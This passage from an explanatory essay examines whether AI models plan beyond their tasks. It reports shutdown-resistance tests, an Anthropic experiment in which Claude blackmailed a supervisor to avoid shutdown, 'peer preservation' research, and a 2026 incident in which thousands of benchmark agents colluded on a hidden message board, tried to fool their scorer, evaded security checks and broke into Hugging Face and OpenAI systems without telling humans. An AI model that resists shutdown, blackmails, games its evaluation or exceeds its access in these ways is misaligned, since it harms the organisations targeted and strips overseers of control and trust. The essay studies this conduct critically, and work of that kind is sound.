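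Palisade's researchers agree that a drive to finish the task explains much of the resistance, and they never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive. Thorstad adds that the task was harmless, that the experiment covered only one kind of task, and that after the first added instruction most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the result, but weaker reasons to dismiss it, since three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time until they were told not to.

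Researchers who accept this explanation disagree about what it implies. Some argue that a model which blocks a shutdown to finish its mathematics is reasoning the same way as Omohundro's chess robot. An instruction can forbid that one action, but a more capable AI would find other useful actions that nobody had thought to forbid. On this view, the AI does not need a lasting goal, because it can work out in each new task that being switched off would stop it from finishing.

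Others find the result more reassuring. If a model's goal comes from its instructions, people can put limits in the instructions too, and a model that stays within those limits is a powerful tool rather than an agent with its own plans.

How long such a goal lasts strongly affects whether an AI would plan its way out of depending on humans. An AI that receives a new task every Monday might secure a server for the week. But if a power station took three years to build, about 150 of these weekly AIs in a row would have to decide to continue the project, and each would have to know what the earlier ones had done. That is unlikely if every AI starts from nothing, but much more likely if they can leave one another notes.

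### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would harm the organisation they worked for. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 had access to invented emails. From these it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

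Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where models independently and intentionally choose harmful actions. According to Anthropic's account of its tests, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, models from every major developer it tested showed at least some willingness to do this. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, to actions that could lead to a death. Anthropic attributed this behavior to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion or error. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

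The experiment was highly artificial. The emails supplied a threat, a deadline and a way to pressure the one person who could remove the threat. An AI in a real office would rarely find all three together, and it would usually have more options. The result shows that a model can choose blackmail in such a situation, but not how often models would face one.

It also doesn't show that Claude had an aim that outlasted its task. A short-sighted AI with work to finish that evening would have a reason to prevent a shutdown at five o'clock, and so would a far-sighted AI that had run out of time, like the weather AI after its managers became nervous. A far-sighted AI with years to spare would probably avoid blackmail, because blackmail would turn the people it needed against it.

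Anthropic acknowledged that its blackmail scenarios involved an imminent threat, and suggested that a model might also act preventively against a person or group who posed no immediate danger. It did not explore this. Preventive action would be much stronger evidence of a strategic AI. Researchers could look for it by starting an experiment weeks before anyone mentions a shutdown and checking whether the model makes itself harder to replace.

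Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research that found this "peer preservation" was more common when a model had information that the scenario included other models. The goal of finishing its own task explains a model's resistance to its own shutdown more easily than it explains peer preservation. The researchers suggest that models may be imitating loyalty learned from human data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents or something like "AI solidarity".

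These explanations predict different behaviour. A model that imitates loyal characters in stories might stop being loyal when the story no longer calls for it. A model that cared about other AIs might help them long after its own task was over, and many short-lived AIs could then work towards a goal that would be reached only after they had all stopped running. Even so, an AI could want other AIs to keep running and not mind that people operated them.

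### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

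Cotra and a METR colleague spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble began with faulty tasks. ExploitGym estimates that nobody could break into 30% to 40% of its programs through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found the other agents. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they got by cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face might have useful information.

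METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
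| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. None of the categories concerns staying switched on or needing people less, though METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The agents sought infrastructure and login details because these might help them cheat, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

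The attack also supports the prediction about capable but erratic AI. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents feared, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of them helped break into a company for information they did not need. Earlier that month, agents had used an internal OpenAI system for distributing software so heavily that they caused an outage and prompted a security investigation. Other agents crashed their own runs while experimenting on the machines they were using.

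Yet the agents were often well organised. They assigned one another work, vetoed risky actions and signed some messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. Shared notes and assignments kept hundreds of copies working on a few projects, although separate copies of a model may give scattered answers, as Hägele and colleagues found. The agents still duplicated work and sometimes conflicted with one another.

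It is harder to tell whether the agents had an aim that outlasted the task. The agent that started the message board was running out of budget when a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The first agent gave the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others. Some agents left programs running to send information to the others after their own runs had ended. One reasoned that it would never see the results, but that helping would be altruistic.

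Agents also took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances. One had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it, but others persuaded it to agree to end its run. This may not be strong evidence against self-preservation, because many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer too early. An agent that expects to fail either way has little reason to keep running, so even a small benefit to others can make stopping worthwhile.

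The agents' projects outlasted individual agents, but most of their work was still aimed at evaluation scores. They planned less carefully for what people might do. METR found that they often tried to get round automated security checks, but in a "fairly myopic" way, dealing with whatever blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents planned to wait until it was restored. A strategist that wanted to stop depending on people would have paid more attention to the people who could end its run.

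The agents were unsafe even though they had no plan for independence. They knew that the attack was outside their task, and ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At most six considered telling a human what was happening, and none tried to. The agents may have helped one another because they treated requests on the message board as instructions, rather than out of solidarity. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases.

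OpenAI set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records because they were so long. Copies of the same model had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had misled it.

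OpenAI has said that agents compromised its own infrastructure after 13 July. This matters more for dependence than the attack on Hugging Face, because people use OpenAI's infrastructure to run and monitor the agents. Agents that controlled enough of it could need people's permission less while still relying on people for electricity and chips, a change that someone watching only for robot factories would miss.

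METR also noticed that a later group of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted the signing method that earlier agents had invented. The investigators did not follow this up because it happened after the period they were studying. The rediscovery suggests how a series of short-lived AIs could carry on a long project. The weekly AIs that had to finish a power station would need a record like this one, and a reason to continue the work described in it.

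The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced what they did. METR says a full investigation might take weeks or months. Researchers could also test directly for an aim that outlasts the task by giving agents tasks they can complete, waiting until the scores are final, and seeing whether the agents go back to the message board. If the agents kept collecting login details after that, a wish to do well in the evaluation would no longer explain their behavior.
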